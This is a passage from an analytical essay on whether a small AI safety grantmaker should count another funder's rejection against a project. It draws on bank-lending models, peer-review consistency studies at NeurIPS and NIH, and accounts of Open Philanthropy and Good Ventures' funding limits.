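Economists have studied the same problem in bank lending. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, modelled banks that test each applicant imperfectly and independently and then compete on interest rates. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, so the average creditworthiness of borrowers falls. Eggenberger (2006), in *Bank Competition and Capital Allocation*, explains that applicants in this model apply to every bank at once and take the cheapest offer, rather than going from bank to bank. With two banks, the one that charges more is left with the people its rival rejected, which gives it a reason to undercut the rival. Eggenberger adds that the results would still hold if the banks' errors were correlated, as long as the correlation was not perfect.

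Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, analysed the case in which rejected borrowers apply to one bank after another until one lends to them or all have refused. Each rejection multiplies the odds that a borrower is good by the same factor, which is one third with the invented figures used here. If the 100 grant applicants also kept applying this way, the results would be as follows.

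| Number of funders | Good projects funded (of 20) | Weak projects funded (of 80) | Grants that go to good projects | Good projects among those all have declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 18.2 | 15.2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 47% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 38% | 0.1% |

The second funder supports about four good projects that the first declined, and the third supports about one that both declined. Almost no good projects remain unfunded after that, but each new funder still pays for at least five weak ones. Shaffer expected the effect to level off in practice, because applying takes effort and people who have been refused several times give up. If good applicants have better alternatives and give up sooner, those who persist will be worse than the table suggests.

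New lenders also attract a backlog of people whom every existing bank has rejected. In data on American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, Shaffer found that new banks wrote off a smaller share of their loans than mature banks in their first year, but about twice the share in their third to sixth years. Inexperience could also explain this pattern, though Shaffer thought this unlikely because regulators require new banks to have experienced staff in key positions. A new grantmaker such as the Transformative AI Fund could attract a similar backlog. If it received as many previously declined applications as fresh ones, the 50 per cent row of the earlier table would apply.

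Shared tests remove the effect, because a borrower who fails at one bank then fails at all of them. Shaffer calculated that 20 banks with independent tests, each 90 per cent accurate, would have the same loan loss rate as 20 banks sharing one test that was 53 per cent accurate. In American cities with more banks, write-offs were higher on commercial loans but not noticeably higher on consumer loans, possibly because consumer lenders consult the same credit bureaus. Loss rates cover only the loans that banks make, so they leave out the good borrowers whom a poor shared test would exclude everywhere.

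### How grants differ from loans

Banks agree that a good borrower is one who repays. Funders often want different things, so a refusal that means little to the next funder is much more common in grantmaking than in lending. A borrower who gets a loan also leaves the market, whereas a project that gets a grant may ask other funders for more, as Apollo Research did. A second funder therefore sees some of the applicants the first one funded as well as those it rejected. If 10 of its 100 applicants had passed the first funder's test, 10 had failed it and 80 had never taken it, 23 per cent of the pool would be good, a higher share than in a pool where no one had been tested.

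Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe how banks screen more strictly in a downturn, which leaves more rejected borrowers in the market and leads banks to tighten their standards further to avoid them. When grant money runs short, funders also turn away projects they would have funded a year earlier, so there are more declined applicants, but each decline is weaker evidence that the project is poor.

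An applicant's silence about other funders can also be harder to interpret than a borrower's silence about other banks. Eggenberger learned from interviews with bankers that business borrowers often show one bank their written offers from others to get better terms. If everyone has applied to every bank, the other banks must have rejected a borrower who has no offers to show. A grant applicant who mentions no other funder may have been declined by several or may never have applied to another.

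Lending and grantmaking differ most in their payoffs. A bank that charges 10 per cent interest earns 10 on a good loan of 100 and can lose the whole 100 on a bad one, so it could not survive if only 37 per cent of its loans were good. A grantmaker might do well with the same proportion. If all grants cost the same and weak projects achieve nothing, funding from the declined pool is worthwhile if a good project is worth more than about 2.7 times its cost, compared with about 1.6 times for a fresh pool.

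Chen made a similar case in reply to Zhang, comparing this kind of grantmaking to seed investment, in which one huge success pays for 99 failures. The start-up programme Y Combinator and one other funder had turned down his own company, the prediction market Manifold, before it received a grant from ACX Grants. Jeff Kaufman objected that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do harm beyond its cost, for example by paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen accepted the point but thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. He described two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about zero, so funding all of them gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so a funder that could not tell them apart would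 do better to fund none.

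## How well one rejection predicts failure: evidence from other fields

Nobody appears to have followed a set of AI safety projects after a funder declined them, so the approval rates of 70 per cent for good projects and 10 per cent for weak ones are guesses. Researchers in other fields have measured something similar. Some gave the same papers or grant applications to separate groups of reviewers and counted how often the groups agreed. Others traced rejected work to see how it turned out. Agreement is easier to measure but is weaker evidence, because two groups can make the same mistake.

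### Two committees for the same papers

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues organised the 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes how they picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two committees. Neither committee knew the authors' names or that another committee was reading the same paper. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out, both committees accepted 99, neither accepted 580, and they split on the other 203, or 23 per cent.

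If one committee had rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.7 per cent for the average paper. If one had accepted it, the other did so 49.4 per cent of the time. A rejection lowered a paper's chances with the other committee by about a third, while an acceptance more than doubled them. Two independent funders with the invented approval rates would produce almost the same results, with the second approving 14.6 per cent of the projects the first had declined and 48 per cent of those it had approved.

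The invented rates thus produce a realistic amount of disagreement, but other rates would also fit the NeurIPS results. If 20 per cent of the papers were good and the committees' errors were independent, the committees must have accepted about 72 per cent of good papers and 10 per cent of weak ones. If 30 per cent were good, those acceptance rates would be about 60 and 7 per cent. A rejected paper would have a 7 per cent chance of being good in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

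The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They turned down only four papers for such a flaw after one committee had accepted them, so the rejecting committee rarely knew of a decisive problem that the other had missed. Funders may know of such problems more often, because they can speak to an applicant's former colleagues, whereas the committees had only an anonymous paper.

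A rejection was much less informative when the bar was very high. The two committees chose 29 and 25 of the papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were chosen by both. A paper that one committee didn't choose had a 2.8 per cent chance of being chosen by the other, barely below the average of 3.1 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that choosing highlights may be more subjective than choosing which papers to accept, but the result fits the expectation that a decline from a very selective funder is weak evidence.

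An earlier experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave similar results. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report that two committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they also estimate that about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

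### Grant reviewers

The most pessimistic result comes from medical research. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

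Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of related results, reports that agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within a panel but was −0.05 between panels. Two panels resemble two funders more closely than two individual reviewers do, so one grantmaking team's consensus after a long discussion doesn't imply that another team would reach the same one.

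However, NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in Pier's study. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show how much this matters in *When zero may not be zero*, using 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only about the best two-thirds of the same applications, the estimate for a single reviewer fell to zero. NIH reviewers could tell strong applications from weak ones but could not consistently rank the strong ones.

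*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) has the same limit. In that study, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. It estimated that three reviewers would give a reliability of only 0.2, and that 12 reviewers would be needed to reach 0.5. NIH had eventually funded all 48 proposals, but it had rejected half of them at first, and the scientists read the rejected versions of those.

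Reviewers also agree more often about what not to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best ones. More expert pairs agreed no more often. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because two reviewers will seldom pick the same applications when few qualify.

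Some grant review is more consistent than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to a large European research programme, even before they discussed them. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for links between agreement and factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects they found were small, so knowing who reviewed a declined application would probably not help a second funder much in judging how far to trust the decision.

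### What became of rejected work

Cortes and Lawrence came closest to following projects after a decline. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they searched for all 1,264 papers it had rejected and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. Review scores correlated weakly with citations among these rejected papers (0.22) and did not predict citations among accepted papers. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

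They could not find the other 584 papers. Some had probably changed title, but authors must have abandoned others, and those were probably weaker on average. The papers they did find may also have improved after rejection. Both effects make rejected work look better than it was when the committee saw it.

Evidence from journals has the same weakness. In 2012 Calcagno and colleagues traced the submission histories of about 80,000 published papers. Papers that had first been rejected by another journal later received slightly more citations than those that had not been rejected. But the sample included only papers that were eventually published, and authors may have used the first journal's comments to improve their work. The result therefore covers only rejected papers that another journal later accepted, whereas a small funder sees declined projects before anyone has selected among them in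 this way.

Grant records have the opposite gap, because they cover only funded projects. Across more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Even among applicants with similar track records, grants with scores one standard deviation worse received about 15 per cent fewer citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, the range in which NIH now makes most of its choices. Within that range, scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in output. If NIH had funded only the better-scored half of these projects, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58 per cent chance of a grant, compared with 50 per cent in a lottery.

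Scores carry some information about a project's quality across the whole range, but very little near the cut-off. A project that narrowly missed a grant from a competitive funder may be about as good as many that got one, but a project the funder rejected at first glance probably isn't.

Rejection predicts failure more clearly in lending, judging by the defaults among Lending Club's apparent rejects and the write-offs at the new banks Shaffer studied. Lenders learn within a few years which loans have failed, so they can correct their screening. AI safety funders get much less of this feedback.

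### Remembered successes

In AI safety itself, the only evidence is scattered anecdotes. Manifold, for example, won its ACX grant after two rejections, and Austin Chen recalls that the company "looked pretty sketchy" at the time. One rejection came from a programme he calls "EA Bahamas" and the other from Y Combinator. Y Combinator invests to make money, so its rejection may have had little to do with what ACX Grants wanted.

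Linch Zhang, a grantmaker, describes looking into some worrying signs in an applicant's history when another funder paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Zhang had not yet rejected the application, but the case shows that a grantmaker's private concerns can be wrong.

Such stories cannot show how often declined projects succeed, because nobody knows how many projects were declined. At the invented approval rates, 1,000 declined projects would include 77 good ones. If funders declined projects at random, they would include 200 good ones. Either number could easily produce a few well-known successes, so hearing about them does not help determine which number is closer to the truth.

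Founders who succeed after a refusal are also more likely to tell their story than those who never found the money, who usually have no results to talk about. Grantmakers' stories may be skewed the other way, because a grantmaker who declines a project may never hear that it went well. Cortes and Lawrence avoided most of this problem by starting from a complete list of rejections, though they lost track of nearly half of them.

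### Approval rates for a Bayesian estimate

Data on reviewer agreement can be used to estimate how often a funder approves good and weak applications. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, define the best applications as those that would score highest if reviewers made no random errors. They calculate how many of these a funder would miss, given the reliability of its reviews and the share of applications it funds. For NIH, which funded 18 per cent, they estimate that about 40 per cent of the funded applications were not among the true best 18 per cent, while 8.7 per cent of the rejected ones were. On these estimates, NIH approved about 60 per cent of the true best applications and 9 per cent of the rest.

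The table compares these rates with others. A lower likelihood ratio means a decline is stronger evidence against a project. The last column applies each ratio to a pool in which 20 per cent of projects are good. The NeurIPS row assumes 20 per cent of papers were good, and the row for a single NIH reviewer applies Bartoš and Martinková's formula to a reliability of 0.34.

| Reviewers | Share approved | Good approved | Weak approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance a declined project is good |
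|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US science grants, 1985 (higher reliability estimate) | 51% | 82% | 19% | 0.22 | 5% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 23% | 72% | 10% | 0.31 | 7% |
| Invented funder | 22% | 70% | 10% | 0.33 | 8% |
| NIH, about three reviewers | 18% | 60% | 9% | 0.43 | 10% |
| NIH, one reviewer | 18% | 47% | 12% | 0.60 | 13% |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 2009–11 (lower reliability estimate) | 5% | 25% | 4% | 0.78 | 16% |

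The invented rates are plausible for a careful panel that funds about a fifth of its applications, but they probably overstate how well a funder judges applications when one busy person makes most of the decisions, as at the LTFF in 2023. A ratio of about 0.6 would fit such a funder better. For a programme that funds one application in twenty, 0.8 may be closer.

The table treats reviewers' shared opinion as the truth. Bartoš and Martinková note that real error rates will be higher wherever that opinion is wrong, which would raise these ratios and make a decline weaker evidence. But a funder that has checked references or seen an applicant's earlier unpublished work knows things that no reviewer could learn from a written proposal, so its decline should get a lower ratio than any panel's.

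If reviewers are less reliable, a declined project is more likely to be good, but the second funder's own decisions are presumably less reliable too. Suppose each funder relies on one reader with the NIH reviewer's error rates, and the two make mistakes independently. About 50 per cent of the second funder's grants would go to good projects if it chose from a fresh pool, and about 38 per cent if it chose from the declined pool. With the invented rates, the share fell from 64 to 37 per cent. A small funder with one hurried reader therefore loses less to adverse selection than a careful one, mainly because it makes more mistakes with fresh applications.

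## Why the largest funder declines

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in late 2024 that outsiders could not tell why it had declined a proposal, and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. He said staff often turned down work they thought was good because another funder was better placed to support it or because they had other priorities that quarter. The approval rates estimated from peer review come from panels that read each application and judge it on merit, so a small funder needs some idea of why Open Philanthropy declined an application before applying those rates to it.

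### Projects below the funding bar

A small funder has the most reason to worry when a larger funder's staff have investigated a project and found it worth less than their other options. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in its 2025 letter that the organisation has tried to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good in each of its funds. Because this standard is relative, a project can fall short of it and still be useful, and a fund with fewer strong options might reasonably pay for it.

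Staff may also know things that the next funder doesn't. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, the head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams mentions more than a decade of watching how grants turned out and the private information funders receive about grantees. Replying to a comment about the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the team lead said that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of SFF's latest grantees too, but that in some cases "I know of specific information that makes me bearish". The team lead did not say how many cases there were, but wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. If Coefficient Giving had already declined those groups, SFF's evaluators were in much the same position as Akerlof's car buyers.

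### Too few grantmakers

Many other projects go without a grant because nobody has had time to assess them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical safety grants. Asya Bergal said that year, in a question session run by Linch and colleagues, that she "wouldn't make strong inferences" about a project's cost-effectiveness just because it had no grant. Her warning applies less to projects that staff assessed and rejected.

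Coefficient Giving was still short of staff after it was no longer short of money. By May 2026 it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money that year. The recruitment post estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Staff had also closed a call for proposals to free up time for recruiting founders of new organisations, so some would-be applicants never got a decision.

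The commenter who had mentioned SFF, and who sometimes evaluates applications for it, was not convinced. They argued that five groups, including Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. In the commenter's view, if that works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

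The team lead answered with four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from the others is scarcer.
- It could spend more usefully, but not well enough to clear the bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue for a renewal or expansion.

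Falling below the funder's bar is the only reason for declining that involves a judgement about value, and that judgement is about the extra money, not the whole organisation. Another funder that came across one of these groups would have little reason to suspect a hidden flaw.

Applicants can also mistake silence for rejection. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* closed in May 2026, and the biosecurity team said it would not reply to every proposal sent afterwards. Someone who emailed the team and heard nothing might tell a small funder that Coefficient Giving had turned them down, even though no one there had made a decision.

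By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was making decisions faster. A typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. Staff sped up decisions partly by shortening their investigations. More applicants may now get a real answer, but a rejection may rest on fewer checks than it did a few years ago.

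### Small and unusual requests

A large funder has less reason to spend staff time on small requests, because each one moves little money. At the LTFF's mean grant of about $35,000, moving $30 million a year would take roughly 860 grants. Oliver Habryka estimated in 2023 that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's community-building team had seven or eight people for its 350 to 450 grants. Linch Zhang guessed that all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams together made about as many grants as the LTFF, each 10 to 20 times as large. If either guess is right, Open Philanthropy's staff spent at least three times as long on each grant as the LTFF's did.

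Open Philanthropy has made some small grants. It gave the University of Warsaw $6,160 to develop a course on effective altruism and Effective Altruism Israel $139,228 to develop information-security talent. It also listed a $10,000 conference grant under AI risk. So even if Open Philanthropy usually declines small requests, an applicant who says "we were too small for them" may be wrong about their own case.

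Some applicants are a poor match in other ways. Muehlhauser thought that local funders suited some kinds of policy organisations outside the United States better, and that some groups would prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's links to particular grantees or AI companies. Being a company does not in itself disqualify an applicant. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it announced that it would donate any equity from those investments to the Against Malaria Foundation.

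None of these mismatches should lower the next funder's estimate of a project. But "not a good fit" is also a polite way to refuse someone, so the next funder has reason to check whether the largest funder's staff had other doubts.

### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy could assume Good Ventures would pay for whatever it recommended. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not by default enter new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said it had stretched its leaders too thin. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, which did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

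Five per cent of Good Ventures' giving is a lot of money for a small funder. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so the exits could have come to as much as $30 million across all causes. By comparison, the LTFF gave away about $9 million in its busiest year.

Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees affected. He cited research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one area that staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. He also said staff would apply a higher bar to grants that took up Good Ventures' limited attention, and that he expected the best remaining opportunities to look stronger to other donors.

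Neither organisation published a full list of the areas, so people pieced one together from grantees' reports. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities said it had lost support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals and, it guessed, significant funding for digital sentience. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but most of the rest had no secure replacement funding.

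Dustin Moskovitz's comments on the announcement complicate the assurance that the exits had nothing to do with value. He wrote that he had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust the process by default. He had first tried to remove problem grants one by one, but found that his impressions when a grant was made did not predict its outcome well enough. Good Ventures then cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. A well-informed donor therefore saw more problems in these areas than elsewhere, but he did not separate the good projects from the bad within them, so the loss of Good Ventures' support is almost no guide to which projects in an abandoned area are weak.

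### Habryka's list and Muehlhauser's reply

In November 2024 Habryka tried to describe the limits from outside. In the comments on Zhang's *A qualitative case for LTFF*, he listed grants that he thought the LTFF would consider and Good Ventures' money could not support, mostly because of public relations:

- work on digital sentience
- advocacy for pausing or stopping AI
- a right-leaning AI think tank
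- building the rationalist community, an online and local movement that overlaps with effective altruism
- high-school programmes such as Atlas
- work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the style of his former research institute
- the prediction market Manifold
- giving promising people copies of a Harry Potter novel popular with rationalists

Habryka called this his best guess. He also had a stake, because he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which hosts the LessWrong forum, and Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone's other programmes. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had previously funded Atlas and was still funding Non-trivial, another programme that works with high-school students. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's priorities had changed drastically in the previous year or two, which explains why it no longer funded Atlas but not why it still funded Non-trivial.

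Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about what a decline now meant. Habryka said that until 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff had told him it would be extraordinary for the organisation to reject a grant that most of them considered much more cost-effective than average. Good Ventures hardly ever refused a recommendation, so a decline was a fair guide to what staff thought. He believed this was no longer true. Muehlhauser answered that it had never been true, because colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never settled the question by majority vote. Habryka replied that he had not claimed they voted, and that staff had described their decisions the way he did as late as 2023.

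Both accounts could be largely right. Grantmakers can disagree about most applications and still agree about a few outstanding ones. After the exits, they could agree that a project was outstanding and still be unable to recommend it to Good Ventures, as Berger's example of digital minds shows. In areas that Good Ventures continued to support, a decline probably still meant that one or two grantmakers had other preferences or too little time.

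Even in an excluded area, staff may have judged a project on its merits. Muehlhauser said his team had spent years looking for right-of-centre AI policy projects for other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. He thought there was enough money but too few good proposals. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work, and that it had been slightly unhelpful to the one or two projects he knew of. Muehlhauser guessed that his colleagues hadn't thought much of those projects. If so, another funder might assume a project was declined because of Good Ventures' preferences when staff had found the proposal weak.

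### How much money comes from other donors

The amount of money these other donors have affects the quality of the projects that remain for a small fund. If they have enough to replace Good Ventures in the areas it has left, they will fund the best projects first. If they have little, good projects will still need support when they apply to the small fund.

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had moved tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors decline most of its recommendations, but he said that, taken together, the recommendations often get projects funded. Both can be true if staff recommend the same project to several donors. For instance, if four donors each independently accepted 30 per cent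 of recommendations, 76 per cent of projects would find at least one backer. Habryka thought that most of the projects Open Philanthropy liked but could not refer to Good Ventures went unfunded, though he would not have been very surprised to learn that 60 per cent of referrals succeeded.

They also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the money. Habryka said that it supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet that the figure for 2024 would be above 90 per cent. He was counting only money that donors would not have given anyway. For example, he credited Open Philanthropy with half of the roughly $20 million a year that one pooled fund received from other donors. Three such funds, at $10 million each, would equal 5 per cent of Good Ventures' $600 million. Muehlhauser said that the 95 per cent was wrong, particularly for his own team,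 but did not offer a figure. Habryka accepted that the share could be much lower in AI governance.

Later figures favour Muehlhauser on the total. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, of which over $200 million came from other donors, so Good Ventures' share was about 80 per cent. The growth rates in Berger's letter imply that other donors gave around $100 million of roughly $650 million in 2024, so Good Ventures' share that year was about 85 per cent. If Open Philanthropy gets credit for only half of the other donors' money, as in Habryka's example, the 2024 share rises to about 92 per cent, and Habryka would have won his bet. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the common view that the organisation was synonymous with Good Ventures as "not quite true anymore".

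These totals probably understate how much AI safety depended on Good Ventures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Coefficient Giving has told prospective donors that it can typically recommend projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety work that Good Ventures funds. It was seeking their money, but the claim implies that Good Ventures' limits exclude some very good projects and that outside donors had not yet funded them all.

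### Reputation

In a podcast interview with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said the risk to reputation had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

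If he is right, the projects that lost out include some that are safe but take a while to explain. A small funder with time to investigate could then do well by funding them. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own, but it sent a written response instead, which the hosts read at the end.

Moskovitz had already objected to this reading of his motives. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected his earlier remarks, in which he called "PR risk" too narrow a description and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. He also felt responsible for what his grants paid for, whatever the public thought. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and objected only to particular misreadings. Habryka also put some of the blame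 on Open Philanthropy, which he thought had made serious mistakes of its own. Another commenter, on the EA Forum's page for the interview *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, suggested that Moskovitz had moral objections to some of what he would have been supporting. That fits Moskovitz's remark that he didn't want to discover he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

Moskovitz worried about being blamed for other people's decisions, and he gave an example. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group for work unrelated to San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. The group later supported Boudin, who was controversial, and people in the city held Moskovitz responsible. Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent regrantor so that others would be responsible for unusual grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway.

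A refusal over reputational risk is weak evidence about whether a project will succeed, but that risk remains when someone else funds it. Zhang wrote in 2024 that the LTFF tolerated more such risk than most funders, but Caleb Parikh later limited what the fund would consider because of the risk to the centre that housed it.

Good Ventures has since relaxed some of its limits. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and of smaller areas such as research on the long-run future. This covers two items on Habryka's list and perhaps a third, Bostrom's work. Open Philanthropy did not mention advocacy for a pause or rationalist community-building.

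### The gaps small funders meant to fill

Zhang's December 2024 case for the LTFF was in effect a plan to find good projects that larger funders had not funded for reasons other than merit. Zhang estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do this. That sum would pay for about ten person-years of work, enough for five to ten people in training and two to five established researchers. Other funders met only part of the need. For example, a Schmidt Futures programme on AI safety excluded research on catastrophic risks, and nobody on Manifund had to look at any given proposal.

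| Gap in 2024 | Why larger funders had left it | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage technical research outside the big labs | Open Philanthropy made large grants and funded little technical work | Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 |
| Moving into the field from another career | Training programmes had started to fill the gap | Coefficient Giving has a standing call |
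| Researchers independent of AI companies | Funders had investments in these companies or ties to their leaders | May widen as people at AI companies become major donors |
| New or unusual areas | Other funders were not interested or took 6 to 24 months to start | Coefficient Giving can approve some new work within weeks |
| Areas dropped for reasons other than impact | Good Ventures had left them | Good Ventures considers some of them again |

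Small funders face more adverse selection where Coefficient Giving has begun to fill one of these gaps, as it has in technical research. They face the least when they fund work that Good Ventures still avoids, or work by people who don't want Good Ventures' money.

### The case for a second large funder

In mid-2026 an adviser to major donors argued that two organisations of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than one twice as big. Grantees now depend so heavily on one funder that a single programme officer can decide whether they survive. The adviser had attended strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think. A separate organisation could support projects that Coefficient Giving had misjudged or could not fund. It could also help spend the wealth that AI companies' founders and employees are expected to give away, which the adviser estimated at $37 billion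 or more.

The adviser doubted that any large funder could more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple in 2026, so that limit may be too low, at least for a single programme. The adviser also runs an advisory business and a small fund, and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

The adviser listed several of the proposal's costs. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from the old one or recruit people with the same views, and its first grants would probably be worse. Harmful projects would also have one more place to apply. The adviser answered that a handful of professional funders who share information would be safer than either one funder or hundreds. Coefficient Giving itself wrote in late 2026 that a diverse set of funders would need to grow to make the best use of the new money.

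A second large funder would make the small funders' position harder, even if it did a lot of good. If it judged projects independently of the first, it would fund most of the good ones the first had declined, so a project declined by both would be a much worse prospect than a project declined by only one. If it also had fewer restrictions than Good Ventures, it would fund much of the good work that now goes unfunded because of its category or concerns about reputation. Small funders could then less often assume that a project had been declined for reasons unrelated to its quality.

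## How small funders act on another funder's decision

A small funder that learns of another funder's decision can copy it, ignore it or ask for the reasons behind it. Linch Zhang of the LTFF did some of each. In the 2023 question session that Zhang ran with colleagues, a reader asked whether partial funding from Open Philanthropy would be a strong signal of a project's value. Zhang answered "Nah" and said Open Philanthropy's evaluations did not play a large part in Zhang's own, though the fund was glad to use them when they saved time.

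Zhang made two exceptions. Open Philanthropy seemed good at avoiding the kinds of harm it cared about, such as damage to reputations, so Zhang spent less time checking for these in projects it had funded. In technical fields where Open Philanthropy had experience, such as biosecurity, Zhang might ask its staff to quickly explain a grant, or sometimes a rejection, because they often knew important facts that Zhang did not. Zhang could still disagree with the decision after hearing their explanation.

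For a while, the LTFF also did less evaluation of organisations (though not individuals) that Open Philanthropy already supported, for a reason unrelated to their quality. Open Philanthropy was giving money to the LTFF and did not want to support the same organisations twice, once directly and once through the fund.

### A shared bar and separate judgements

In 2021 and 2022, the LTFF tried to some degree to use the same funding bar as other longtermist funders, which in practice meant matching Open Philanthropy's. A shared bar makes one funder's decline more informative to the other, because a difference in bars can't explain it. The two funders can still disagree about whether a project clears the bar.

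The funding bars of the LTFF and Open Philanthropy diverged in 2023, when the LTFF ran short of money. Zhang thought that the LTFF's weakest funded projects at the time were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. So another funder had less reason to worry about an applicant the LTFF rejected that summer than about one it rejected in 2022. Zhang expected the bars to converge again by about October if fundraising went well.

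The LTFF was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who ran community-building grantmaking there, supervised the chairs of both the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure. She also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly met Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, both chairs would step down and Parikh would report to a different board member. Parikh hoped these changes would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and let EA Funds support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising.

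Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with an offer to add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy wanted to amplify the views of outsiders who had evaluated the funds and liked them. The LTFF had received the full amount by 21 December 2023, which implies that other donors gave about $1.75 million.

Parikh expected the funds to reach some different decisions from Open Philanthropy by making their own estimates. He did not plan to count a rejection by Open Philanthropy in a project's favour. Zhang also intended to further reduce the influence of Open Philanthropy's judgements.

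### Obvious projects and overlooked ones

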